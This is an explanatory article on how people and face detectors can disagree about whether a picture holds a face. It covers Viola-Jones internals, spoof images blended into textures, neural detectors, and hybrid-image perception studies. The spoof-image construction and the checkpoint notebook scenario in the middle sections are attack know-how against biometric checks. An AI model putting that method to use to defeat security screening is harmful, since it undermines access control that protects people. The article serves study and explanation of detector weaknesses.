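# Hybrid images that show a face to a detector but not to a person, or the reverse

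## What it means for a person and a detector to disagree about a face

Face detection means deciding whether a picture contains a face and, if so, where. Software does this when a camera logs in a user, a social network suggests tags for a photograph, or a security system watches an entrance. People do it too, and on ordinary photographs people and software usually agree. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (McCoyd and Wagner, 2016) begins with two pictures on which they disagree. A person sees texture or scattered abstract dots, but a standard face detector finds a face in each picture. The left-hand picture works only when the file is fed directly to the software. The right-hand one also works through a camera. When McCoyd and Wagner showed it on a tablet and filmed the screen, the detector reported a face 97% of the time.

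Their target was the Viola-Jones detector, a 2001 design that compares the average brightness of rectangles in a picture. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review of the field by the National Academies, calls that design outdated because it works poorly with changes of lighting, turned heads and partly hidden faces. Neural face detectors, which learn their own features from training images, have replaced it, so the two pictures prove nothing about the software in a phone or a border gate today. They do show that a person and a detector can disagree about whether the same picture contains a face, a disagreement called a perceptual gap, and that someone can cause it on purpose.

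### Four possible outcomes

The person answers yes or no, and so does the detector, which leaves four outcomes.

| | Detector reports a face | Detector reports no face |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees a face | Both (an ordinary portrait) | Only the person (a portrait under heavy pixel noise) |
| Person sees no face | Only the detector (the two pictures above) | Neither (a photograph of bare granite) |

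McCoyd and Wagner's pictures are spoof images, built so that a detector reports a face that people do not notice. Much cruder changes to a photograph can also produce both kinds of disagreement. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, ran photographs through a series of filters and uploaded them to Facebook. Random noise on every pixel, one of the "machine-hurting" filters, made Facebook's detector miss most faces, though people could still find them easily. Darkening the whole picture until it was nearly black was "human-hurting" because it made faces hard for people to find but barely affected the detector.

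The table records what the person and the detector each reported, and either can be wrong. The darkened photograph contains a face that the detector correctly finds and the person misses. Many people see a face in a power outlet (an illusory face), and a detector that reports none is correct. The "only the detector" cell therefore holds both false positives (reports of a face where there is none) and correct detections that people missed, and a study that only counts disagreements will mix the two.

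Spoof images are hard to judge because McCoyd and Wagner make each one from a photograph of a real person, and traces of that person remain in the pixels. Calling the detector's answer a mistake means letting human observers decide what counts as a face. That rule seems reasonable, but it makes the judgment depend heavily on who the observers are, and in this study they were the authors.

The "only the person" outcome often occurs in images that nobody designed to cause it. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which presents a set of face photographs labeled for ethnicity and sex, reports from earlier work that detectors tend to miss dark-skinned people more often than others. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a 2025 study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. In certain realistic scenarios in that study, some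 current systems that rely on older, openly available methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects and about 76% of darker-skinned subjects.

Whether a detector finds a face depends on its settings as well as its method, so "the detector" in the table has to mean a particular program with particular settings. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated images of 4,991 synthetic people, from passport photographs to poor surveillance stills. SCRFD, a neural face detector, found no face in 14.9% of the images. Adding a second detector as a backup reduced this to 3.4%. A commercial system failed on 22% at its default setting and on 3.3% once Geradts lowered the minimum distance it would accept between the eyes. Some of the faces were only about 32 pixels wide, and people might have missed a few of them too.

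### Finding a face and naming it

Three activities have confusingly similar names. Face detection is software deciding whether an image contains a face, and where. Human face recognition here means a person noticing that a picture contains a face. Identification is a person or program deciding whose face it is. Much of the literature, including McCoyd and Wagner, uses "facial recognition" to mean identification by software.

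A system that identifies people normally works in a fixed order. As the National Academies describe it, a detector finds the face, and may rotate, centre and resize it. A feature extractor then turns the resulting crop into a list of numbers, the template. A comparator takes two templates and returns a single number for how similar the faces are. Wilber and colleagues divide the work into five steps, with two between detection and feature extraction in which the software locates the eyes, nose and mouth, then warps the face towards a standard pose. At the end the system either checks the face against one claimed identity or searches a database for a match. Some systems stop after detection, for example to count people passing through an area, and the Congressional Research Service notes that others merge steps. But detection still usually comes first. Seven of the eight identification systems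 that Geradts tested received their faces from SCRFD or its backup, and the eighth had its own face detector.

McCoyd and Wagner studied detection because, they argue, any attack on identification must begin by fooling the detector. This claim is too strong, because someone who wears a mask to pass for a colleague still has a face for the detector to find. The argument does hold for an attack that adds a person who is not there.

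Because the later steps depend on detection, the two kinds of disagreement also have different consequences. If the detector misses a face, the later steps have nothing to work on and identification fails. If it reports a face in a patch of texture, the texture is identified as a person only if the later steps match it to someone, which McCoyd and Wagner did not test.

People, too, can notice a face without knowing whose it is. *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces* cites evidence that detection typically takes less than 100 milliseconds, and that people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar faces, can still tell that a face is present. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* reviews research in which stretching or squashing a face made it harder to detect but barely affected recognition of who it was. It is less clear whether the brain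 treats detection and recognition as separate problems, as engineers typically do, and *Task-Specific Codes for Face Recognition* poses this as an open question. Tests of whether people can name a face, or match two photographs of it, therefore do not measure whether they notice a face, which is what matters for the perceptual gap.

### Mixing two pictures

To hide a face from people, McCoyd and Wagner mix it with a cover texture, a picture without a face in it, such as granite, sand, or plain white or gray. The simplest mix is a weighted average at every pixel p:

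mix(p) = r × cover(p) + (1 − r) × face(p)

The blend ratio r is the cover texture's share of the mixed image. At r = 0 the image is the untouched face, and at r = 1 it is only the cover. Suppose a pixel has brightness 60 in the face and 200 in the granite cover, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). With r = 0.25, the mixed pixel has brightness 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 60 = 95.

A single number like r measures how much of each picture goes into the mix, but not which kind of detail survives. Describing that requires spatial frequency, which measures how fine the detail in a picture is, in cycles per image. One cycle is a light band plus a dark band. Suppose a picture is 112 pixels wide, a common size for the face crops that identification software works on, and is filled with vertical stripes 7 pixels wide, alternately light and dark. One cycle takes up 14 pixels, so the picture holds 112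 / 14 = 8 cycles per image. The finest stripes it can hold are one pixel wide, which gives 56 cycles per image. In a face, broad shading has low spatial frequencies, while eyelashes and skin texture have high ones.

Enlarging the picture to 256 pixels stretches the stripes with it, so the count stays at 8. But how fine the stripes look to a viewer depends on distance. If the picture spans 4 degrees of the visual field, its 8 cycles come to 2 per degree. From twice as far away, it spans about 2 degrees, so the same stripes come to about 4 per degree and are harder to make out.

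In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) gave the term "hybrid image" its strict sense, which is the coarse content of one picture added to the fine content of another. A viewer sees the fine picture up close and the coarse one from a few metres away. In a looser sense, the term covers any mix that two observers, such as a person and a detector, read differently. A face blended evenly into granite can be a hybrid only in the loose sense, because both pictures contribute at every spatial frequency, from coarse to fine. Oliva and colleagues point out that laying one face transparently over another produces a picture whose appearance does not change with distance. Results about strict hybrids therefore do not automatically apply to blends.

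Spoof images also fit two published definitions of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it more narrowly in its glossary, as a modified sample that makes a model in use misclassify or misbehave. The best-known adversarial examples start from a picture that the model classifies correctly and change it so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the model's answer changes. Making a spoof image instead changes people's answer while the detector's stays the same throughout.

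### Why it matters who else is looking

Whether a person would notice the face doesn't affect the detector, but it can matter a great deal to an attacker. McCoyd and Wagner distinguish unattended settings, such as a thumbprint reader in an empty corridor, from attended ones, where a guard or bystander could notice a trick played on the camera. In an unattended setting, an attacker can hold up a photograph of an authorised person, but this would look absurd in front of a guard. McCoyd and Wagner imagine somebody who walks through a checkpoint holding a notebook against the chest, as if after consulting some notes, with a spoof image on its cover. The guard sees a notebook, while the camera system counts an extra person. The attacker's eventual aim would be to have the system identify that extra "person" as somebody with access, a step McCoyd and Wagner left to later work.

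NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) still use this distinction. They classify identity checks by whether they are remote or on site and whether a trained agent takes part, and the highest level of assurance requires an attended session on site. Their meaning of "attended" is stricter than McCoyd and Wagner's, which includes passing colleagues and occasional review of the video.

The notebook is a more plausible threat where people are around but nobody checks the system's output against the scene. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks partly by which inputs the attacker is free to present. An unwatched attacker may present anything, but if a guard is present, the input must be "non-suspicious", meaning that a human would take it for something genuine. Gilmer and colleagues doubt, though, that an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular person would settle for fooling only the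 software, when a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well. They add that a guard might compare the match on the screen with the person at the gate. That check would also expose the notebook, since nobody resembling the match would be standing there.

Some people want the opposite outcome for privacy. A whistleblower or a bullied student may be happy for friends to see them in a photograph but not want software to find their face. Wilber and colleagues give two reasons for such a person to try to evade detection rather than identification. First, a photograph in which software finds no face attracts no attention, because people upload pictures without faces all the time. Second, if the software finds a face but cannot identify it, the social network may ask the uploader's friends to name the person. The measures available in 2016 had social drawbacks. Glasses with infrared lights,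 for example, wash out the face only for a camera, but they look odd and make the wearer more memorable.

A missed face can also work against privacy. Some tools alter a face in a photograph so that software can no longer identify it, and many of these have to detect the face first. In the tests in *FairDeFace* (2025), two such tools, CIAGAN and Fawkes, processed only 85% and 72% of the images, respectively, because of the limits of their built-in detectors. A face that the tool misses is left unaltered, and another detector may well find it.

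### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers can analyze a detector to find which features of a picture its output depends on, and so why it might classify a given texture as a face. To learn what a person would see in that texture, they have to show people pictures and vary the viewing distance, the viewing time or how much detail remains. These experiments fill in the human half of the table but not the detector's half.

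A single spoof image is enough to show that the "only the detector" cell is not empty for one detector, provided people really do miss the face. A thousand more from the same search would not show how often such pictures occur in ordinary life. Failure to construct one is weak evidence that the cell is empty, since a better method may succeed. McCoyd and Wagner failed with three simple ways of mixing before a guided search worked.

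Estimating how often people and detectors disagree requires testing both on the same pictures. Wilber and colleagues describe one such test by Scheirer and colleagues, who hid varying amounts of a face. People reached 60% accuracy with as little as a quarter of the face visible, while Google's Picasa software needed 60% of the face to do about as well. These rates depend on the pictures the researchers chose, and a different selection could widen the gap or close it.

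Deployed systems are harder to study because the companies that run them rarely explain how they work. Wilber and colleagues uploaded their photographs through test accounts and recorded the boxes that Facebook drew around faces. This method tests the product people use, including any processing the company does before detection. But it shows only the boxes, not how close a missed face came to being detected, and the results apply only to the system as it was on the day of the upload.

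## How a face detector reads a picture

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) presents the detector that McCoyd and Wagner later fooled. Viola and Jones designed it for speed. A 1996 system, described in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), found faces by sliding a small neural network across the picture. It was slow on the computers of the time because the network had to run at every position and size. Viola and Jones replaced the network with tests that needed much less computation. Their detector ran about 15 times faster, processing 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer, and digital cameras used the method in the 2000s.

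### Rectangle features

The detector examines one 24-by-24-pixel grayscale window at a time and decides whether it contains a face. It does this by computing rectangle features, not by comparing the window with a stored picture of a face. A two-rectangle feature is the sum of the pixels in one rectangle minus the sum in an adjacent rectangle of the same size. A three-rectangle feature compares a central rectangle with its neighbours on both sides, and a four-rectangle feature compares the two diagonal pairs in a block of four. Viola and Jones's fuller account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), puts the number of possible features in one window at 160,000. The window has only 576 pixels, so the features overlap heavily.

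Some features have an obvious meaning. One of the most useful compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks, since the eye region is usually darker. Another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

Adding up the pixels of large rectangles over and over would be slow, so the detector first builds a table of running totals, the integral image. Each entry in the table is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself. Here is a made-up picture of four rows and four columns:

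| Row | Pixel brightness | Integral image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 9, 17, 26, 34 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 12, 22, 33, 44 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9, 6 | 19, 37, 57, 74 |
| 4 | 8, 7, 7, 8 | 27, 52, 79, 104 |

The two middle pixels of row 3 are 8 and 9, which add up to 17. To get this sum from the table, the detector starts with 57, the total for the first three rows and columns. It subtracts 33 to remove the rows above and 19 to remove the column on the left. This removes the top left corner twice, so the detector adds that corner's total, 12, back once: 57 − 33 − 19 + 12 = 17. The same steps for the two middle pixels of row 2 give 33 − 26 − 12 + 9 = 4. The feature that compares the two strips has the value 17 − 4 = 13. It is positive because the upper strip is darker than the lower one, as eyes are darker than the cheeks below them. Summing a rectangle of any size takes only four table entries.

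### Boosting many weak tests

A feature becomes a test once it has a threshold. For a window x, the test returns

h(x) = 1 if p × f(x) < p × θ, and 0 otherwise,

where f(x) is the value of the feature, θ is the threshold, and p is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of the comparison. Such a test is called a weak classifier, with good reason. Viola and Jones found that even the features they selected early in training were wrong on 10% to 30% of examples, and those they selected late were wrong on 40% to 50%, hardly better than a coin toss.

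AdaBoost, the training algorithm, combines weak classifiers into a strong one. It starts with 4,916 hand-labeled faces and several thousand windows without a face, and gives each example a weight. In every round it picks the single feature and threshold with the lowest weighted error, ε. It then multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by β = ε / (1 − ε). If ε is 0.2, β is 0.25, and the misclassified examples, which had a fifth of the total weight, now have as much weight as all the correctly classified ones. The next feature therefore has to do well on the examples the last one got wrong.

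The strong classifier accepts a window when

α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … ≥ ½ (α₁ + α₂ + …), with α = log(1/β).

A test with an error of 0.2 gets a weight α of about 1.39, and one with an error of 0.45 gets about 0.20. A window can fail many tests and still count as a face if it passes enough of the others.

With 200 features, a strong classifier found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one window in 14,084. Viola and Jones scanned 75,081,800 windows in a test set of 130 images, or about 578,000 per image, so a detector with this error rate would report roughly 40 false faces per image. They judged that a practical detector needed an error rate closer to one in a million.

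### The cascade

Adding more features would lower the error rate, but it would also slow the detector down. Viola and Jones instead arranged strong classifiers in a sequence, called a cascade, that rejects a window as soon as it fails one stage. In the 2004 version, the first stage uses two features to reject about half of all non-face windows while keeping nearly every face. The next stage has ten features, and later stages have more. The whole cascade has 38 stages and 6,060 features, but most windows fail so early that the detector computes only eight features per window on average.

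The pass rates of the stages multiply. If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it, the cascade passes about 90% of the faces (0.99¹⁰) and about six in a million of the non-faces (0.3¹⁰).

To train each later stage, Viola and Jones ran the unfinished cascade over about 9,500 photographs without faces, which contain some 350 million windows, and used its false positives as the non-face examples. Each stage thus learned to reject windows that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. But these examples all came from ordinary photographs, so the detector was not trained on pictures made to fool it, and low error rates on photographs do not guarantee that it will reject such pictures.

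On a test set of 507 faces, the finished detector found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false detections. Loosening the thresholds raised the detection rate to 94.1% but increased the false detections to 422. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a ready-made Viola-Jones cascade finds the faces of all three astronauts in a photograph of the Apollo 11 crew, but also falsely detects a face in the fabric of Buzz Aldrin's sleeve.

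### Brightness and size

The same face gives larger feature values in strong light than in dim light. To correct for this, the detector divides each feature by the standard deviation of the window's pixels, which measures their contrast:

s² = (sum of squared pixel values) / N − m²,

where N is the number of pixels and m is their mean. A second integral image, built from the squared pixels, supplies the sum of squares cheaply. If a photograph becomes darker because every pixel shrinks by the same factor, the features and the standard deviation shrink together and their ratio does not change. Normalization has limits, though. Viola and Jones noticed failures on faces that were very dark against a bright background. They also found that covering the eyes usually defeats the detector, while covering the mouth usually does not.

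To find faces of different sizes, Viola and Jones scanned each picture repeatedly, enlarging the detector by a factor of 1.25 each time. Other programs keep the window at 24 by 24 pixels and shrink the picture. Either way, the detector reads a large face about as coarsely as a small one. A window 24 pixels wide can hold at most 12 cycles, so finer detail affects the result only if some of it survives the averaging or shrinking. A person looking at a large picture from close up can see finer detail than that.

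Because slightly shifted windows often pass too, one face usually sets off several detections. The detector merges those that overlap into a single box.

### The file that McCoyd and Wagner attacked

McCoyd and Wagner used the default frontal-face cascade from OpenCV, a free library of vision software that supplies ready-made cascade files. According to *Face Detection*, a set of student project notes on building the detector in hardware, this file has a 24 by 24 window and 25 stages, compared with 38 stages in the cascade of the original papers. The notes do not give the number of features. In *Acceleration and energy consumption optimization in cascading classifiers for face detection*, Corpas, Costero and colleagues (2024) ran a pretrained face cascade with the same window size, the same number of stages and 2,913 weak classifiers. That is very probably the same file, or a conversion of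 it, so 2,913 is the best available figure for the number of tests that a spoof image had to get through.

OpenCV's stages also differ slightly from the original design. Each test adds one of two stored numbers to a running sum, depending on which side of the threshold the feature's value falls, and the window passes the stage if the sum is high enough.

### Why very different pictures can pass

A rectangle feature depends only on the sum of the pixel brightnesses in each rectangle. Suppose a rectangle holds 24 pixels, half with brightness 40 and half with brightness 80. They add up to 1,440 whether they form an eye, a checkerboard or random speckle, though the three look nothing alike to a person. Rearranging the pixels within the rectangle doesn't change the feature. It doesn't change the standard deviation of the window either, since the window still contains the same pixels.

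Pixels can be rearranged freely within a rectangle only if a single feature is considered, because most pixels lie inside the rectangles of many features. A rearrangement that doesn't change the total brightness of a large rectangle may still move brightness from one small rectangle to another. The early stages mostly use large rectangles, and an image that isn't a face can easily pass them. The later stages use smaller rectangles, which leave less freedom to rearrange the pixels.

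The detector applies 2,913 tests to a window of 24 by 24 pixels, which contains only 576 pixels. If every test fixed the exact value of its feature, no pixel in the window could change. The full images that McCoyd and Wagner used measure 120 by 96 pixels, or 11,520 in total. That is about four pixels for every test, but the ratio is misleading because the tests apply to the window rather than the whole image.

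Each test checks only whether a feature lies above or below a threshold, and a stage needs only a high enough total. A window that passes by a margin can therefore change slightly at every pixel and still pass. Shrinking the picture allows further changes. If the detected square is the full 96 pixels wide, each pixel of the window represents a block of 16 pixels in the image. The software either averages the 16 or uses only some of them, depending on how it shrinks the picture, so many different blocks produce the same window pixel.

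OpenCV limits this freedom somewhat. By default it reports a face only where several overlapping windows pass, and each window divides the picture into blocks slightly differently. Many pictures that look little like a face will probably still pass, but it doesn't follow that a person would fail to see the face in any of them. The pictures must keep some form of the coarse pattern of dark eyes above bright cheeks, and people may well see it too.

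### What blending does to a feature

The arithmetic also predicts what happens when somebody mixes a face with a cover texture. Let F be the value of a feature, measured as a difference in average brightness so that the size of the rectangles drops out. Because a feature only adds and subtracts pixels, its value in the mix is the weighted average of its values in the two pictures:

F(mix) = r × F(cover) + (1 − r) × F(face).

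A flat gray or white cover has no differences in brightness, so F(cover) is zero for any feature whose rectangles balance, and the feature shrinks to (1 − r) × F(face). The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the normalized value doesn't change. For example, a feature of 40 in a face whose standard deviation is also 40 has a normalized value of 1.0. At r = 0.75, both numbers fall to 10, and the normalized value is still 1.0.

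When McCoyd and Wagner blended a face into a flat gray cover, the detector lost it above r = 0.45. By this calculation, the face should have remained detectable until it was so faint that rounding to whole brightness levels destroyed it, which would happen at a much higher r. The formula describes the features correctly but evidently leaves out something that the program does. A rule that skips windows with very little contrast would explain the result, but this is a guess.

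A textured cover brings contrast of its own. If its light and dark spots are unrelated to those of the face, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the mix is

s(mix) = √((1 − r)² × s(face)² + r² × s(cover)²).

Suppose both pictures have a standard deviation of 40, the feature is again 40 in the face, and r = 0.5. If the texture is fine enough to average out within each rectangle, F(cover) is close to zero and the feature falls to 20. The standard deviation falls only to √(20² + 20²), about 28.3. The normalized value therefore drops from 1.0 to about 0.71, and the face now fails a test with a threshold of 0.8 that it used to pass.

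But this loss is small when the blend contains only a little texture. With granite, McCoyd and Wagner lost detection above r = 0.16, where the formula gives 0.98 for two pictures of equal contrast, a loss of 0.02. Something else probably weakens detection more, most likely the part of the texture that does not average out. If the texture's pixels vary independently, F(cover) has a typical size of s(cover) × √(2/n) for two rectangles of n pixels each. With s(cover) = 40, this is about 5.7 for rectangles of 100 pixels and about 28 for rectangles of 4 pixels. At r = 0.16, the 4-pixel rectangles then have a random error of about 0.13 in normalized value, several times the loss from the added contrast. Real granite has grains larger than a pixel, so its brightness averages out less well and the errors should be larger.

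These errors are random, so some push a feature the way an attacker wants and others push it the opposite way. An evenly blended texture includes both kinds, but a search that tries one pixel at a time can keep the helpful changes and undo the rest.

### How neural face detectors differ

In a Viola-Jones detector, people designed the features as sums over rectangles, and training only chose among them. A neural face detector learns the features too. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture and records how strongly each grid responds to each patch. The next layer does the same with those responses, and after dozens of layers a single number can depend on a large part of the picture. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the final output. The resulting features can respond to curves, fine texture, color or the surroundings of a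 head, and people usually can't describe in a sentence what a given feature measures.

RetinaFace, a widely used detector from 2019, starts with a fixed set of anchor boxes rather than moving a window across the picture. The anchors are squares of various sizes laid out in a regular grid. On a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, the original design places 102,300 anchors, from 16 to about 406 pixels wide. In one pass, the network gives every anchor a score for whether it contains a face, and computes corrections to the box's position and size and the positions of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Several anchors usually fit the same face, so the program keeps the box with the highest score and discards those that overlap it heavily.

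The training data have changed as much as the method. WIDER FACE, the usual training set for detectors of this kind, contains 32,203 photographs with 393,703 labeled faces, many of them tiny, blurred, turned away or partly hidden. About 40% of the photographs are for training and the rest for tuning and testing. Viola and Jones trained on fewer than 5,000 faces, all upright and seen from the front, and their detector became unreliable when a head tilted sideways by more than about 15 degrees. People drew the boxes around the faces in both sets, so a neural detector learns to match human judgments about ordinary photographs. Like the cascade, it learns little about kinds of pictures that are rare in its training data.

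The score is a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the confidence threshold above which a detection counts as a face. That choice can greatly affect how many faces the detector finds. *OpenVeil* (2026), which presents a tool for masking people in video datasets, includes a test of RetinaFace on footage of 172 people. The detector found a face for 66 of them at a threshold of 0.05 but for only 33 at 0.5. A low threshold also leads to more false detections. When the test extended each face box to cover the person's body, the setting that covered the most people put a false box on 22.6% of everyday frames.

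The blending calculation does not apply to these networks. In a Viola-Jones detector, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of a flat cover on the features. RetinaFace does not normalize each window this way, so if it tolerates low contrast, it has learned to do so from examples. The argument from rectangle sums also fails, because the networks' features are not sums over rectangles, but a weaker version of it still holds. A color picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains more than 1.2 million numbers, and a detection requires only that one score exceed a threshold, so a vast number of pictures must produce a detection.

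### Which detectors people use now

No single detector has replaced Viola-Jones as the standard. The clearest recent survey, *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), covers only the automatic reading of facial expressions. It describes Viola-Jones as the standard real-time detector before deep learning and MTCNN as the default for photographs taken outside the laboratory. MTCNN keeps the idea of a cascade but replaces the rectangles with three small neural networks, each of which checks only the candidates that the previous one passed. The survey also mentions a system that uses RetinaFace, with Google's lighter MediaPipe detector as a fallback. In forensic work, Geradts used SCRFD. All four newer detectors are neural, but researchers' choices are weak evidence of what runs in a phone or an airport gate.

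Viola-Jones is still in limited use. Corpas and colleagues chose it in 2024 to save time and energy on cheap, low-power boards such as the Raspberry Pi. OpenCV still offers it, though no longer prominently. Huamán's *Cascade Classifier*, a tutorial in the OpenCV documentation, now directs readers to a separate collection of contributed modules for the cascade files.

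## Experiments on what people see in mixed images

A Viola-Jones detector shrinks every face to a window that can hold at most 12 cycles, whereas the detail people take from a picture depends on how far away they stand, how long they look and what they are looking for. Much of the evidence for this comes from hybrid images in the strict sense, because a viewer's answer shows whether they used the coarse picture or the fine one.

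### Building a hybrid image

Oliva and colleagues make a hybrid H from two pictures, I₁ and I₂:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

The multiplication applies to spatial frequencies, not pixels. A Fourier transform first rewrites each picture as a sum of light-dark waves, from broad to fine. The filter G₁ then multiplies each wave of I₁ by a gain between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for broad waves and close to 0 for fine ones. G₂ has the same shape, so 1 − G₂ keeps only the fine detail of I₂. Adding the two filtered pictures gives the hybrid.

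Both filters follow a Gaussian bell curve, and the cutoff c is the frequency at which the curve has fallen to one half. The gain at any frequency f is therefore G(f) = 2^(−(f/c)²). In one of Oliva and colleagues' examples, the cutoffs are 16 cycles per image for the coarse picture and 48 for the fine one, which gives these gains:

| Cycles per image | Gain for the coarse picture | Gain for the fine picture |
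|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 7% |
| 32 | 6% | 27% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 96 | 0% | 94% |

The gap between the two filters' cutoffs affects what people see. Oliva and colleagues combined the coarse content of an angry man's face with the fine content of a stern woman's. When the filters overlapped strongly, the image looked ambiguous up close. When they overlapped little, it looked like the woman up close and like the man from a few metres away.

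### Why the picture changes with distance

People see contrast poorly when detail has many cycles per degree of visual angle. *Spatial frequency integration during active perception* (Brady and Oliva, 2012) used hybrid faces 10.9 cm high with cutoffs of 30 and 55 cycles per image. From half a metre, each picture spans about 12.4 degrees, so 55 cycles per image is 4.4 cycles per degree, which people see easily. (The paper gives 6.2 degrees, the angle of half the picture.) From three metres, the picture spans 2.1 degrees, and 55 cycles per image is 26 cycles per degree. Brady and Oliva calculate that viewers lose nearly all of the fine face at that distance.

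This explains why the fine face disappears from far away, but not why the coarse face disappears up close. By the same calculation, the coarse face remains visible at every distance in the experiment, so something in the fine face must stop people from noticing the coarse one.

Blending two pictures by plain transparency does not make one replace the other as the viewer steps back, because each picture has the same gain at every frequency, r for one and 1 − r for the other. Stepping back therefore removes fine detail from both alike. The blend also does not separate the pictures by scale. In an ordinary photograph, edges at one scale tend to coincide with edges at the next. Oliva and colleagues found the same pattern when they added two whole pictures together, but the scales of a hybrid fell into two unrelated groups.

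The argument assumes that the two pictures divide their contrast between coarse and fine detail in a similar way, as two faces do. This assumption fails for a face and a patch of fine sand, because most of the sand's contrast is in fine detail and much of the face's is in broad shading. A viewer who steps back from an even blend of the two should lose sight of most of the sand and see the face at half its original contrast. A blend can therefore behave much like a hybrid if the cover texture is fine enough.

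### Walking towards a face and away from it

Brady and Oliva also tested whether the way a viewer reaches a given distance affects what they see. They made 18 hybrids, each from a neutral and an emotional photograph of the same person, and showed each one between its two originals. In one task, eight people stood at marked distances from 0.5 to 6 metres and chose the original that the hybrid resembled more. In another, the same people walked towards or away from the screen and stopped when the hybrid looked equally like both.

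When participants walked toward the hybrid, they stopped within about 11 cm of the point predicted by their standing judgments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they walked away, they kept seeing the fine face for 107 cm past the predicted point. When they stood still at that distance, they chose the fine face only 23% of the time. Eighteen other people sat in a chair while the hybrid grew or shrank on a monitor, and their delays were almost the same, equivalent to 109 cm when it shrank and 12 cm when it grew.

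Brady and Oliva think this is sensible, because people lose information as they walk away and should trust their earlier, better view, but gain information as they approach and should reconsider. If the same holds for a face under a texture, someone who sees the texture up close and then walks away should keep seeing the texture at distances where a newcomer would notice the face.

That step is uncertain, because these participants always knew which two faces to expect. Brady and Oliva contrast their result with a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, in which people did not know what a picture might show. People who first saw a very blurred version had more trouble recognizing the picture as it came into focus. Apparently, a wrong first guess can persist when the viewer has no alternative in mind.

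### Viewing time and the viewer's task

People can see either picture in a hybrid without changing their viewing distance. In *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, Schyns and Oliva (1994) flashed hybrids of two scenes, such as a city and a highway, for 30 or 150 milliseconds. They then showed a normal photograph, and participants said whether it matched. Participants were more accurate when the photograph matched the coarse scene after 30 milliseconds, and when it matched the fine scene after 150 milliseconds. They could still match the fine scene after 30 milliseconds if it was shown without a coarse one, so the short flash was long enough to see fine detail.

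Three years later, the same two researchers found evidence against the obvious reading, that people always process coarse content before fine content. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, showed 15 people a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, covered it with another pattern, and then asked them to name a normal photograph. The hybrid sped up the naming of both its scenes, by 25 milliseconds for the coarse one and 47 for the fine one, with no reliable difference between the two gains, so both scales had been available from the start.

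In their next experiment, 24 people first saw six pictures, each with a recognizable scene at one scale and structured noise at the other. The pictures then changed, without announcement, to hybrids of two scenes, with each hybrid shown for 135 milliseconds. People who had started with coarse scenes named the coarse scene 73% of the time, and those who had started with fine scenes named the fine one 72% of the time. All but one said afterwards that they had noticed only one scene per picture. Several remembered the pictures as noisy, as if they had looked through a dirty window.

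Ruiz-Soler and Beltran (2006), in *Face perception*, point to a control group of 12 people who had no such preparation. Four relied on the coarse scene, four on the fine scene and four on both, and again nobody noticed that the image contained two scenes. Individual viewers of the same spoof image may therefore differ for no apparent reason.

A picture that people don't notice can still affect them. In a third experiment by Oliva and Schyns, a fine scene that people denied seeing made them 29 milliseconds faster at naming the same kind of scene in the next picture. A person who reports no face in a texture may likewise have registered part of it, but for the perceptual gap they would still count as having missed the face. Repetition also made the trick less reliable, and four of the 16 participants in this longer experiment noticed the double pictures. A guard who sees the same notebook every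 morning might also notice its double picture.

The effect of viewing time has not replicated well. *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures affects rapid scene categorization* (Brand and Johnson, 2014) showed people the same kinds of scenes for 32 or 150 milliseconds and asked them to choose the category from a list. They preferred the coarse scene at both durations. Difficulty seeing the fine scenes does not explain this, because eight students in a separate test were better at confirming the fine scene in a hybrid than the coarse one. The switch may not have recurred because the question changed from "does this match?" to "what was it?"

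The task also affects which part of a hybrid face people use. In *Dr. Angry and Mr. Smile*, Schyns and Oliva (1999) combined a coarse face of one sex with a fine face of the other, each with a different expression. After seeing the image for 50 milliseconds, people who had to name the emotion mostly went by the coarse face, while those who had to name the sex used the coarse and fine faces about equally often. As with the scenes, people did not report seeing two faces. After reviewing research on faces and spatial frequency since the early 1970s, Ruiz-Soler and Beltran concluded that no fixed band or fixed order explains the results, and that people use whichever scale holds the information their task requires. Unfortunately, none of these hybrid experiments had people judge whether the picture contained a face at all.

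### How one picture hides another

Masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see, is strongest when the two have similar spatial frequencies. Letters, for example, are hardest to read in noise at about 3 cycles per letter. Oliva and colleagues used this to design a font for private reading. They put the text in fine detail and added a coarse, text-like texture with a cutoff of 3 cycles per letter. People could read the text from less than a metre away but not from two metres. The texture caused this limit, because the same finely filtered text was readable from much farther away without it.

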